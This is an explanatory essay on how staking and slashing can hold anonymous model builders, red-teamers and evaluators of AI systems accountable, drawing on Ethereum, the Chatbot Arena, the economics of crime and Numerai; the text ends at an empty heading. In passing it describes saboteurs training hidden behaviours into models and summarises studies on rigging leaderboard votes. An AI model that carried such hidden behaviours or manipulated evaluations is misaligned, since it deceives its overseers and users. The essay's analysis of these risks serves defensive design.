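# Staking and slashing as accountability for anonymous contributors to AI systems

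## What a stake is and why unnamed contributors are asked for one

A stake is money, or tokens on a blockchain, that a contributor locks up when taking on a piece of work and stands to lose if the work proves bad. Slashing is the penalty, in which the system takes part or all of the stake under rules fixed in advance. The tokens may go to somebody else, or the system may destroy them, which is called burning. Both practices come from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in sync without a common owner. Edgington's (2026) *Part 2: Technical Overview*, part of his online handbook to the Ethereum blockchain, traces the word "slashing" to Slasher, an algorithm that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2014 and named for its "harshly punitive nature".

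Some AI projects have since adopted staking because they accept models, computing work, test results and judgements from anonymous contributors, which are people, groups or programs known only by an account or a cryptographic key. Nobody can take these contributors to court or recognise them if they return under a new key.

Contributors include model builders, who supply trained models, parts of models, or model predictions; red-teamers, who attack an AI system and report the faults they find; and evaluators, who score what others have made. Bittensor, a network that pays unnamed contributors for AI work, calls its evaluators "validators", a word that has another meaning on Ethereum.

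Any contributor can shirk. A builder can hand in a cheaper model than the one the project paid for, a red-teamer can send guesses, and an evaluator can give everything a middling score without reading it. Contributors who can see each other's answers before the deadline can also copy them, so many projects use commit-reveal, in which everyone first submits a sealed answer and opens it later, when copying no longer helps. Lying takes more initiative than shirking. A red-teamer can invent a flaw, and an evaluator can mark up a friend's model or his own. Sabotage is the most serious case, as when a builder trains in a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal, or a red-teamer keeps quiet about a real flaw in order to use it. A saboteur's reward may come from outside the project. Work is honest if it is done as promised, and safe if it does no harm once in use. Honest work can be unsafe,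 since a builder can deliver exactly the model the contract describes and that model can still be dangerous.

### Accounts that cost nothing to replace

An employer can dismiss a careless worker, a client can sue, and a tradesman can get a bad reputation around town. These penalties work only if the person is still there, under the same name, when the fault is discovered. In 2008, the MIT researchers Ford and Strauss blamed failures of accountability more on disposable online identities than on anonymity itself. A user banned for spamming, for example, can open another account.

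*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how disposable names undermine cooperation. A large population meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who cheat get 0, and a cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history. When names are permanent, nearly everybody keeps cooperating if players follow the rule of cheating only against those who broke it in the previous round. The rule fails when new names are free, because a cheater can return next round as a newcomer with a clean record.

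Cooperation then survives only where veterans treat newcomers badly at first, so that taking a new name carries a penalty. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players whom newcomers replace each round. With α at one in ten, that is about 0.95. The loss falls mostly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where a few players make mistakes or act maliciously, no other arrangement does noticeably better.

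An entry fee for each name would replace the hazing of newcomers, but when people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter the rich can exclude the poor. Suppose a rich player minds losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. If cheating once brings an extra 1, the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich player. A poor player who would earn 10 by cooperating for ten rounds will not pay that. A stake is easier on honest contributors than a fee because they get it back, but it still shuts out anyone who cannot raise the sum.

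When names are easy to create, one party can also hold many at once to gain votes, rewards or chances, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that this is hard to stop without a central authority that vouches for identities. Without one, a system can tell two strangers apart only by setting them a task that one party could not perform alone. A party with a thousand times the resources of the weakest participant the system would admit can therefore pass as a thousand participants. If the system tests applicants at different times, the number has no limit, because the party can reuse the same resources for each new name.

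Douceur wrote about computing power, storage and bandwidth, but his argument also applies to money. A stake prevents the reuse of resources during the lock-up period, when the owner cannot withdraw it and use the same coin to back a second account. However, someone with a thousand times the minimum stake can still run a thousand accounts.

### Slashing on Ethereum

Slashing works most cleanly on Ethereum. An Ethereum validator is an account that deposits ether (ETH), the network's currency, and votes on which blocks of transactions belong in the ledger. At the end of September 2026, validators held a record 43.8 million ETH, 35.9% of the supply (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls*, 2026).

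Every validator signs its messages with its own key. The Ethereum project's guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three slashable acts: proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two rival blocks, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another and so in effect changes history. In each case the validator has signed two messages that contradict each other, and anyone who has both can prove it. Once another validator puts that proof into a block, the network takes the stake automatically, without anyone having to weigh testimony.

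*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines the formal ideal, accountable safety. If the ledger's safety fails, cryptographic proof must identify at least a set number of the violators, and the probability that it ever identifies an honest validator must be negligible.

A validator's penalty rises with the amount of stake slashed around the same time, on the reasoning that a lone fault is probably an accident and a mass fault may be an attack. A validator with 32 ETH that offends alone immediately loses 0.0078125 ETH, which the network burns, and then takes 36 days to leave, with small further losses. A second penalty comes on day 18. In Edgington's notation, it is the smaller of B and 3SB/T, where B is the validator's own balance, S is the total balance of the validators slashed in the surrounding 36 days, and T is all the ether at stake. Each offender loses about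 3% of its balance if 1% of the total stake offends together, and all of it if a third does.

The designers reached this leniency in stages. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows the initial penalty rising from about 0.25 ETH to 1 ETH over successive upgrades, then dropping to its present level. Edgington had argued that the initial penalty should be abolished because it had only ever punished small operators for misconfiguring their machines.

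The record bears him out to a large extent. By June 2026 Rated's *Slashings*, a running count, stood at 573 validator keys slashed in 151 separate events, the largest involving 77 keys. Operators with more than 5,000 keys accounted for 243 of them and people staking on their own for 227. As far as Edgington could determine, every case but one came from an operator running the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps in the hope of staying online if one failed. (The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators.)

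Some of these accidents were large. The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021) reported that a technical issue cost the firm Staked around 18 ETH across 75 validators in February 2021. On 10 September 2025, one validator was slashed, and 39 more were slashed an hour and a half later. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributed both incidents to keys handled outside its system. SSV had an interest in clearing its own software, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a notice from a community group, also blamed the operators.

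False slashing is a penalty on a contributor who worked honestly. It is not obvious whether these cases count, because the operators did sign contradictory messages but seem to have meant no harm. A cryptographic proof shows what a key signed but not why, so slashing based on even a perfect proof will penalize honest people who sign contradictory messages by mistake.

The count is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the list could be short either because stakes frightened attackers off or because hardly anyone wanted to attack. A list of caught offenders also doesn't give the detection probability, which is the chance that someone finds bad work and traces it to the stake behind it before that stake can be withdrawn. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that 81% of the 248 slashings up to May 2023 came within ten slots (about two minutes) of the offence, but this covers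 only offences that somebody noticed. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (He and Li, 2022) found that over 75% of slashable acts went unpunished in data from a leading block explorer. It could not yet establish whether the fault lay in Ethereum's design or in the explorer, so the figure is not yet a reliable measure of how often offences go unpunished.

Even on Ethereum, only some misconduct leaves proof. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (Kannan and Deb, a16z crypto) contrasts double-signing, which produces two contradictory signed messages, with censorship. A validator that leaves out someone's transactions has signed nothing contradictory, and no algorithm can show that the omission was deliberate. Most bad AI work is similarly hard to prove, because a careless evaluation does not come with a second signed message that contradicts it.

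### Votes without stakes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical procedure turns these choices into a commercially important leaderboard. Most of these evaluators are unknown to the site, and none of them has to put up a stake.

Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank. Both used copies of about 1.7 million past Arena votes, not the live ranking. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and raising the lowest-ranked model they tried by four places took 381. Min, Pang and colleagues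 (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, rigging raised a model 15 places over about 27,000 added votes, while ordinary voting on the same scale moved it one place.

Later work found similar results. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes, a gain of two or three places took under 2% of the total. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can reorder the top, which suggests that narrow leads would be fragile even if every voter were honest. All of these results come from simulations, and the Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings.

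Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack on the Arena by adding the total price of the accounts needed, the total price of the actions taken, and a one-off outlay for preparation. Without defences, preparation would be nearly the whole cost, and they put it at $440, though the Arena has always had some defences. Requiring logins makes each account more expensive, and limits on use force the attacker to buy more of them. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, raise the cost of each action, and a rule that discounts repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action. In the simulation, raising the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 interactions because the model seldom came up, so on these figures that rule alone would raise the cost to roughly $450,000. The rule may do little where a model is easy to recognise, and a rich attacker could still hire real people to vote.

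Requiring a stake from every voting account would also raise the price of manipulating votes. But the stake would be hard to slash fairly, because a preference has no ground truth, meaning no independent fact to score it against, either at once or later. A site can only look for odd patterns. Huang and colleagues tested a detector that flags a voter whose choices would be rarer than one in a hundred among honest users. That error rate may be acceptable for setting votes aside, but if each flag led to slashing, about one honest voter in a hundred would lose money every time the detector ran.

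### Three jobs of a stake

The Arena case shows that a stake can be useful for one purpose but useless for another. Discussions of staking often don't distinguish between these purposes.

Stakes are usually thought of as a deterrent. Kannan and Deb, writing for an investor in blockchain companies, measure deterrence by the cost of corruption, which is what an attacker must spend or lose to make a staked system give a false result. If N validators each stake S, an attack might need a third of them. If a successful attack only destroys the value of everyone's tokens, validators who refuse a bribe lose as much as those who accept, so a tiny bribe can persuade them all. If the system instead slashes only the guilty validators, which requires identifying them, the attack costs at least N/3 × S.

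A stake also signals confidence. Builders expect their money back if they have tested their models carefully, but not if they know the models are worthless, so a project can learn something from their willingness to stake before it runs any tests. The signal depends on judging that makes bad work lose its stake more often than good work. Differences in wealth also make it less reliable, since a rich contributor can be careless with a sum that a poor and careful one could not raise.

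Finally, a stake makes it harder to open many accounts, even if nobody ever loses their stake. This helps a project that is flooded with accounts, as the prediction tournament Numerai was early on, or with worthless bug reports. However, a refundable stake adds little cost. A thousand accounts at $100 each tie up $100,000, but if the money comes back after a month and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the real cost is about $400. A refundable stake therefore limits attackers to as many accounts as they have the money to stake. To make those accounts expensive, the project has to keep some of the money, through a fee or slashing.

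Friedman and Resnick considered such a forfeitable bond in a footnote and saw an advantage in plain entry fees, because a bond needs some central authority to determine that its owner has misbehaved. A blockchain program can now hold and seize the bond without such an authority, but it cannot determine misbehavior itself, except in the rare case where two signatures contradict each other. For other work, a project may wait for ground truth or run spot checks, which compare a random sample with answers known to be right. It may let other stakeholders vote, as some oracles (systems that report facts about the outside world to blockchain programs) do. Or it may use peer prediction, which needs no ground truth and pays evaluators based on a statistical comparison of their reports with each other. Each of these methods can err, and an attacker can try to defeat most of them through deception or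 bribery. An assessment of any staking scheme should therefore start with who or what establishes that the work was bad, before considering the size of the stake.

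## How large the stake has to be

Once a project has a way to establish that work was bad, it can calculate how large a stake it needs. Let S be the stake, and let g be what a contributor would gain by cheating, such as a bribe or the profit from a rigged score. Let c be the value of the effort a contributor saves by cheating. Finally, let d be the probability that cheating is detected, and f the probability that an honest contributor is slashed by mistake.

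A contributor who earns w and works honestly ends up, on average, with w − c − fS. A cheat who keeps both the pay and the gain, even after the project catches him, ends up with w + g − dS. Honesty therefore pays if

(d − f)S ≥ g + c.

A stake deters cheating only if d, a cheater's chance of losing it, is higher than f, an honest contributor's chance of losing it. If the two are equal, no stake is large enough to deter cheating. If f is higher than d, a larger stake makes cheating more attractive.

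Honest people also have to be willing to take part. Their pay must cover their effort, the amount they expect to lose by mistake, and what their stake could have earned elsewhere. With a yearly return of r and a lock-up period of t years, this condition is w ≥ c + fS + rtS.

Suppose that g + c is $1,000, f is 1%, capital can earn 10% a year, and the project locks it up for six months.

| Detection probability | Stake needed | Expected loss from false slashing | Cost of locked capital | Pay needed above effort |
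|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,040 | $20 | $102 | $122 |
| 10% | $11,100 | $111 | $556 | $667 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $250 | $1,250 | $1,500 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |

At 2%, the project has to hold a $100,000 stake to deter a contributor who could gain $1,000 by cheating, and pay each honest contributor $6,000 in compensation. The required stake is also sensitive to small errors in f at that level. If f is really 1.5%, the stake must double to $200,000, and few projects will know their error rates to within half a percentage point.

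Some mistakes come from the checks. If a check catches 90% of bad work and condemns 1% of good work, a project that checks 10% of jobs needs a stake of about $11,200. If it checks only 2%, the stake rises to about $56,200, but an honest contributor's expected loss from mistakes stays at $11 because fewer checks produce fewer mistakes. Other mistakes happen whether or not anyone checks, such as when a contributor's machine crashes before a deadline that the system enforces automatically. These are more troublesome because checking less often lowers d but leaves f unchanged.

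The condition above assumes that a cheat keeps his gain even when caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for making firms in a supply chain accountable for their records, compares this with the case where detection reverses the gain. Ignoring false slashing and saved effort, the stake must exceed g/d if a caught cheat keeps the gain and g(1 − d)/d if he loses it. Reversing the gain lowers this minimum from 2g to g when half of all lies are detected, but only from 50g to 49g when one in fifty is. Withholding a cheat's pay is therefore a poor substitute for catching more cheats.

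Collusion can lower d. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, counts a manipulation as detected only if honest agents form a majority of those handling the task and at least one of them spots it. Its pessimistic figure for each honest agent's chance of spotting the manipulation is 0.33. If one of three agents is colluding, d is about 55%, and a stake of about $1,800 deters a $1,000 cheat, assuming no false slashing. If two are colluding, honest agents are no longer a majority, so d is zero and no stake is large enough to deter cheating.

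### Rare checks and heavy penalties

The idea that a large penalty can make up for rare checks comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time. If they are indifferent to risk, only the product of the punishment and the probability of conviction matters. Society could therefore halve the probability, double the fine and deter as much crime while spending less on police. Fines cost society little because someone else receives what the offender pays. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that society should catch almost no offenders and set fines high enough to ruin those it catches.

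Becker pointed out that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The estimates he cited for seven American felonies suggested this pattern. If people who cheat staked systems also like risk, a large stake with rare checks will deter them less than the deterrence condition implies, because that condition assumes indifference to risk.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered enforcers who can take bribes. According to an online summary, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), the government in their model pays enforcers enough to make bribes unattractive and can recoup the cost through an entrance fee. If a bribe is worth $1,000 and the government catches one bribe-taker in ten, the job must be worth $10,000 more than the next best one. An officer who buys the job for $10,000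 and earns the money back over an honest career has in effect posted a bond. A project could treat its evaluators the same way, since they are also enforcers whom someone may want to bribe.

Ordinary employers rarely ask for bonds, which *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) treats as a puzzle. In the paper's simplest model, a firm spends nothing on monitoring, pays the going wage and takes a bond at least as large as the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. But real firms monitored a great deal. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors.

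Workers' lack of cash didn't seem to explain why firms didn't require stakes from them, because firms could at least have taken what money new workers had. The law explained more. American and English courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties that exceed the loss from a breach, but deterring breaches that are rarely detected requires such penalties. Dickens and colleagues suspected that fairness mattered most, because managers hesitate to punish workers out of proportion to the offence, and honest workers resent the threat of such punishment. A blockchain program can take a stake without going to court, but honest contributors may still resent the threat, and an anonymous contributor can leave more easily than an employee can.

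Unlike Becker's fines, which cost nothing until somebody imposes them, stakes also tie up honest people's money from the start. Suppose that in the example above a thorough check costs $500 and always catches bad work, and that f stays at 1%. Checking 2% of jobs costs the project an average of $10 a job in checks and $6,000 in extra pay. Checking every job costs $500 in checks and about $61 in extra pay. The cheapest choice is to check about 36% of jobs, for a total of roughly $350 a job, while Becker's limit of almost no checks would be the most expensive.

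### Contributors with little to lose

No penalty can take more than the offender has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and may therefore take too little care or engage in an activity that is too dangerous. An anonymous contributor is an extreme case because only the stake can be taken, however rich the contributor is.

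A stake has to be larger if the project lets it back several jobs at once. At a detection probability of 10%, a stake of $11,100 deters a contributor from cheating on one job to gain $1,000. But a contributor who cheats on 20 such jobs at once gains $20,000 and can lose at most $11,100.

How large the stake must be also depends on what contributors are slashed for. Shavell compared strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they took less than due care. People with fewer assets will take due care under negligence, because doing so frees them from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes them less likely to have to pay. A project may therefore need a smaller stake if it slashes contributors for skipping a required test rather than whenever a model later fails, provided it can tell whether they ran the test.

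The closest legal parallel to a required stake is a rule that only people with a certain amount of wealth may do something risky. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a rule keeps out people who would be careless, but also some people whose activity would be worth more than the harm it risks. He proved that the best requirement is always smaller than the full harm. People with assets just short of the full harm have nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does almost no damage and allows some worthwhile activity. Shavell's earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people willing to pay for the full expected damage.

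Insurance or a loan might help poorer contributors meet the stake requirement. In Shavell's 2005 model, compulsory insurance does better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, it may do worse, because insured people have less to lose. Someone who stakes borrowed tokens and can walk away from the loan also has less to lose, because the lender bears the loss. The lender therefore has to monitor a borrower whose name it may not know.

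### Splitting a stake among accounts

If rewards and penalties are both proportional to the stake, a contributor gains nothing by splitting it. An average return of 5% earns a total of $500 on one account with $10,000 or on a hundred accounts with $100 each. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) calls the requirement for penalties "identity invariance", meaning that splitting a stake among accounts that behave identically must not change the total slashed. Ethereum's second penalty meets this requirement for keys that are slashed together, because an operator loses the same share of the stake however many keys it is split among.

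*Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (2025) requires that no player can expect higher rewards from a set of smaller accounts than from a single one. One of the reward policies it studies fails this test.

Flat rewards per account give people a strong incentive to split their money across many accounts. If each account needs a stake of $100 and earns $10 a month for taking part, someone with $10,000 earns $10 a month from one account and $1,000 from a hundred.

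Payouts that are convex in the result, so that a good result adds more than an equally bad one takes away, also favour splitting. Suppose an account gains 20% of its stake for a good prediction and loses 5% for a bad one. A contributor with no skill can put $5,000 on each of two accounts and have them predict opposite outcomes. One account gains $1,000, the other loses $250, and the owner is $750 richer whatever happens. With gains and losses of 20% each, the trick earns nothing. Prizes for the top few entries have a similar effect, because an account that finishes last loses no more than one that just misses a prize. (If the reward is instead convex in the size of the stake, so that doubling the stake more than doubles the reward, it pays to merge accounts.)

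Proportional rules are not enough unless the jobs each account can take are also limited in proportion to its stake. If a contributor splits $11,100 evenly over ten accounts, and each account can still take a job on which cheating is worth $1,000, each account has a stake of $1,110, only a tenth of what it needs.

### Where the slashed money goes

An operator who keeps slashed stakes has a reason to find fault with good work, which raises f. Dickens and colleagues thought workers would therefore refuse to post large bonds with an employer they didn't trust. Giving the money to an outsider, as baseball teams do when they donate players' fines to charity, only partly solves this problem. An employer who could send a worker's bond to the Red Cross could still threaten to do so to demand harder work or lower pay, and an operator who can burn a stake could use that threat in the same way.

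Burning slashed tokens can also benefit the remaining holders. a16z crypto's essay on slashing points out that if the total value of the tokens stays the same, destroying some makes the rest worth more. A person who holds a fifth of the remaining tokens then gains about $20,000 when the system burns $100,000, and so has a motive to get a rival slashed. The people whom the bad work harmed get nothing beyond their share of that gain.

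Paying the victim fixes this but encourages false claims and can give a client a reason to provoke the fault. Dickens and colleagues mention this "induced breach" as a common explanation for why courts dislike contractual penalties. When accounts are anonymous, the cheat may also be the victim under another name and collect his own stake. The a16z essay proposes that clients buy insurance beforehand and that slashed stakes go to the insured in proportion to their cover. That would rule out claims from people without cover, though a cheat could buy cover as well.

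A project that has no way to detect cheating may prefer to reward informers. Becker and Stigler had proposed letting private enforcers keep the fines of the offenders they convict, but Landes and Posner (1974) showed in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that this would lead to too much enforcement. High fines make up for rare detection so that society can spend less on catching offenders, but they give private enforcers a reason to spend more. In the worked example, informers who kept the whole stake would have reason to spend up to $100,000 to catch a $1,000 cheat.

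They would also have a reason to accuse innocent people. Becker and Stigler wanted enforcers who lost a case to pay the defendant's legal costs, and a staking scheme could likewise require a deposit from each accuser.

The size of the informer's reward is also hard to set. If an informer receives 10% of a $100,000 stake, the cheat can offer $50,000 for silence and both will be better off. If the informer receives 90%, a bribe would save the cheat less than $10,000, but he can report himself from a second account once discovery looks likely and lose only $10,000.

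The Erasure protocol, a blockchain system for deals between strangers, lets one party pay to destroy the other's stake. Suppose a buyer must pay $1 to destroy $10 of a seller's stake. The price discourages buyers from punishing on a whim, and they can't profit from the destruction itself. But it also discourages them from punishing a real cheat, because punishment only adds to the buyer's loss. The threat works if the buyer is angry or wants a reputation for punishing cheats. Such a buyer can also threaten an honest seller, for example by demanding $5,000 in exchange for not spending $1,000 to destroy a $10,000 stake. A competitor who would gain $2,000 from the seller's ruin could also pose as a buyer and pay the $1,000.

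### The price of corrupting a whole system

Many staked systems decide by vote, so an attacker has to control or bribe enough voters to change the result. The a16z essay's case for slashing compares what a validator ends up with after refusing or accepting a bribe. Let S be the validator's stake and R the usual reward for taking part, and suppose there is no slashing and a successful attack makes the token worthless. A validator who refuses the bribe has S + R if the attack fails and nothing if it succeeds. One who accepts has S plus the bribe if the attack fails and only the bribe if it succeeds. Accepting is therefore the better choice, whatever the other validators do, if the bribe is even slightly more than R when the attack fails and slightly more than zero when it succeeds.

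With slashing, stakers who refuse a bribe keep their stake S even if the attack succeeds, and those who accept lose it whether or not the attack succeeds, so each bribe has to be worth at least S. *STAKESURE* (2024) sets out the same payoffs. If an attack needs a third of N equal stakes, the bribes must total at least N/3 × S, which is the essay's figure for the cost of corruption.

The figure assumes that d is 1 and f is 0. Suppose 99 evaluators have each staked $11,100 and an attacker needs to bribe 33 of them. The formula gives about $366,000. But if d is 10% and f is 1%, an evaluator who cheats expects to lose only about $1,000 more than an honest one, and bribes totalling $33,000 would be enough. The attacker would need even less if cheating saved the evaluators some effort.

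The essay compares this cost with the profit from an attack. The simplest upper bound on that profit is the total value the system protects. Limiting how much money can move in a given period lowers the profit, so a project that can't afford larger stakes may do better to reduce what an attacker could gain.

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden examine when slashing can work as intended on a blockchain that anyone may join. They consider an attacker who makes honest participants accept conflicting versions of the ledger. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every such attack costs the attacker part of their investment while honest participants lose nothing. This definition excludes punishment through a general fall in the token's price, which they call "scorched earth" because it hurts everybody.

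If honest participants may sometimes be offline, no protocol has this property against an attacker with half the resources. When two groups have equal resources and one is malicious, the malicious group can ignore the other, build its own version of the ledger and publish it later. A newcomer can't tell which group was honest, so a rule that punished the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed.

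If message delays have no known limit, an attacker needs only a third of the resources to show different ledgers to two honest groups that can't yet hear from each other. He can then sell his stake before they discover the conflict.

Budish and colleagues also proved that a protocol can have the property if honest stakers stay online, messages arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake. The attack must leave proof of guilt, and the honest participants must receive it and agree on the penalty before the attacker can withdraw. The lock-up period therefore has to leave time for emergency communication, which might take days or weeks, and the longer lock-up adds to honest contributors' capital costs.

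Even under these conditions, the attacker may not lose everything. The attack requires misusing only a third of the total stake, so an attacker who holds half the total can keep a third of his holding. He would still lose a third of all the stake, the same amount as in the a16z formula. Moreover, the theorems concern conflicting ledgers, where signatures can prove guilt, but signatures can seldom prove guilt for bad AI work.

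If there is no penalty after an attack, the attacker's only cost is holding the resources while the attack lasts. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding $50 million of tokens for a day costs less than $7,000. Budish and colleagues conclude that the consequences after an attack offer the best hope of deterring attackers.

*Too Late to Slash* (2026) questions whether slashing makes it dangerous to prepare an attack. A validator who wants to rewrite the ledger needs partners. Without slashing, he can look for them by signing two conflicting blocks and seeing who follows. Slashing would take his stake for this. But if potential attackers can find each other at no cost, they can wait to sign conflicting blocks until they have enough stake to succeed. The risk of losing their stake in a failed attack, which is half of the a16z argument, then deters them much less.

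### When the staked token falls in value

Budish and colleagues held prices fixed in their definition, but many systems take stakes in their own token, whose price may fall after an attack. If it falls by a fraction δ, slashing takes only (1 − δ)S from a validator who accepted a bribe. If validators expect the attack to succeed, a bribe slightly larger than that will persuade them, because they would lose the rest of the stake's value even if they refused. For the 99 evaluators, even with certain detection, a fall of 80% cuts the cost of corruption from $366,000 to about $73,000. In a complete collapse, the cost is almost zero, as it would be without slashing.

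If validators expect the attack to fail, they expect their tokens to keep their value, and the full stake deters them. The same stake can therefore protect strongly or weakly, depending on what each validator thinks the others will do. An attacker can also bet against the token beforehand and profit when its price falls, which increases g.

The price might not fall. Budish and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that such attacks crash a cryptocurrency's price. A system can also take stakes in a token whose price doesn't depend on the system. The a16z essay gives the example of a small network secured by ether that is also staked on Ethereum. An attack on the small network would probably not affect the price of ether, so the attacking validators would lose nothing unless they were slashed, and the slashed ether would still have real value.

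An ordinary market downturn can also make a stake too small. If the token halves in price while the bribe is in dollars, a stake that was just large enough is now worth half of what is needed to deter the bribe. The project can require extra tokens at the start, which raises honest contributors' capital costs, or demand more when the price falls, which may drive out contributors who can't afford to add any.

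## Stakes settled by later results: the Numerai tournament

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund that Richard Craib founded in 2015, buys stock predictions from people it knows only by their accounts, and increasingly from AI agents. It can judge a prediction without a jury by checking the stock market a few months later.

Modellers download market data from Numerai, train models on their own machines and send back a file with one number for each stock. The fund averages the files into a single forecast, called the Meta Model, and trades on it. For most of its history the fund disguised the data because, as Craib explained in *Staking, Signals, and Other Techniques for Intelligence Coordination*, users could otherwise take it and start their own funds. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026), released on 16 October, contains real stock identifiers, so modellers now know which companies their predictions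 cover.

### Skill, luck and overfitting

Numerai usually can't inspect the models because, according to its *FAQ*, it receives only the predictions unless a modeller chooses to upload the model. Good results on past data can mislead the fund, since a modeller can keep trying variants until one does well. Suppose he makes 1,000 models that guess at random whether the market will rise or fall each month. About 21 will be right in at least 15 of 20 past months. If he submits only the best, the fund sees an impressive record and has no way of knowing about the other 999.

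A model is overfitted when it fits the quirks of old data and fails on new data. In *Numeraire*, Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017) pointed out that competitions encourage people to overfit on purpose when scores on historical data decide who wins. Limiting how often people can test their models helps, but Craib and colleagues thought this made tournaments much less pleasant to take part in.

Scoring predictions on live markets solves the problem of reused data, but random predictions can still score well by luck. Craib said that before Numerai introduced staking, someone created thousands of accounts and flooded the tournament with random signals, hoping some would get lucky. Without stakes, the lucky accounts could win and the rest would lose nothing.

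A modeller knows things the fund doesn't, such as how many variants he tried and whether he held out some data for testing. Numerai introduced stakes to make him act on that knowledge.

### The 2017 auction

The first scheme used a new token on Ethereum, Numeraire (NMR). Each tournament had a fixed prize pool in dollars. A modeller bid a pair (c, s), where s was the stake in NMR and c was the NMR he was willing to risk for each dollar of prize money. A successful bid therefore won s/c dollars. A high c meant accepting poor odds, which Numerai took as a sign of confidence.

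After the holding period, Numerai went down the list from the highest c to the lowest. Models that had done well won their prizes and got their stakes back, and Numerai destroyed the stakes of those that had done badly. Once the prize money ran out, everyone further down got their stake back and won nothing. "Doing well" meant a log loss below −ln(0.5), or about 0.693, which is the score of a model that gives every yes-or-no outcome a 50% chance. (Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and lower is better.)

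Craib and colleagues gave an example with five bidders and a pool of $3,000:

| Bidder | c | s (NMR) | Prize sought | Beat the benchmark? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSW | 5 | 10,000 | $2,000 | No | Loses 10,000 NMR |
| Xirax | 4 | 2,000 | $500 | Yes | Wins $500 |
| Phil Culliton | 1.5 | 3,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Wins $2,000 |
| Daenris | 1 | 5,000 | $5,000 | No | Loses 5,000 NMR |
| Abriosi | 0.5 | 300 | $600 | Yes | Wins the remaining $500 |

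Let p be the probability that a model beats the benchmark, and let e be the number of NMR that one dollar buys. The bidder wins s/c dollars with probability p and otherwise loses tokens worth s/e dollars, so his expected gain is

p × s/c − (1 − p) × s/e.

This is zero or more if p ≥ c/(c + e). If one NMR costs a dollar, a bid of c = 4 makes sense only for someone who thinks his model has at least an 80% chance of success.

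The condition Craib and colleagues give proves only that bidding too high is a mistake. They concluded that bidding too low is also a mistake, and that the auction therefore makes modellers reveal their true confidence, but a low bid can be more profitable. A bidder who believes p is 80% and stakes 100 NMR worth $100 has a true limit of c = 4. If he bids 4, he has an 80% chance of winning $25 and a 20% chance of losing $100, for an expected gain of zero. If he bids 2, he could win $50, and his expected gain is $20. He should therefore bid as far below his limit as he can without the pool running out before it reaches him. How far depends on what he expects the others to bid.

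A bid is therefore a lower bound on confidence. Someone who bids 2 must believe p is at least 67%, but may believe it is 80% or 95%. The order of the bids may still be informative, because more confident bidders will bid higher if everyone shades their bids in much the same way. The paper says that honest bidding is an optimal strategy in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the next-highest bid. It uses a first-price auction anyway because that format is simpler and harder for colluding bidders to exploit.

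The auction doesn't necessarily keep guessers out either. Someone who moves each forecast very slightly away from 50% at random will beat the benchmark about half the time. With NMR at a dollar, Abriosi's bid of 0.5 breaks even at a success rate of one in three, so a guesser who makes the same bid profits on average whenever there is enough left in the prize pool to pay the guesser. The auction prevents this only if enough skilled participants bid higher and use up the pool first.

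Honest low bidders have the opposite problem. The pool tends to reach them when the models above them have failed, and if all the models are similar, theirs will probably have failed too. A model that succeeds 60% of the time overall might succeed only 40% of the time when the pool reaches it. If NMR is worth a dollar, that lowers the highest sensible bid from 1.5 to 0.67.

### The rules in late 2026

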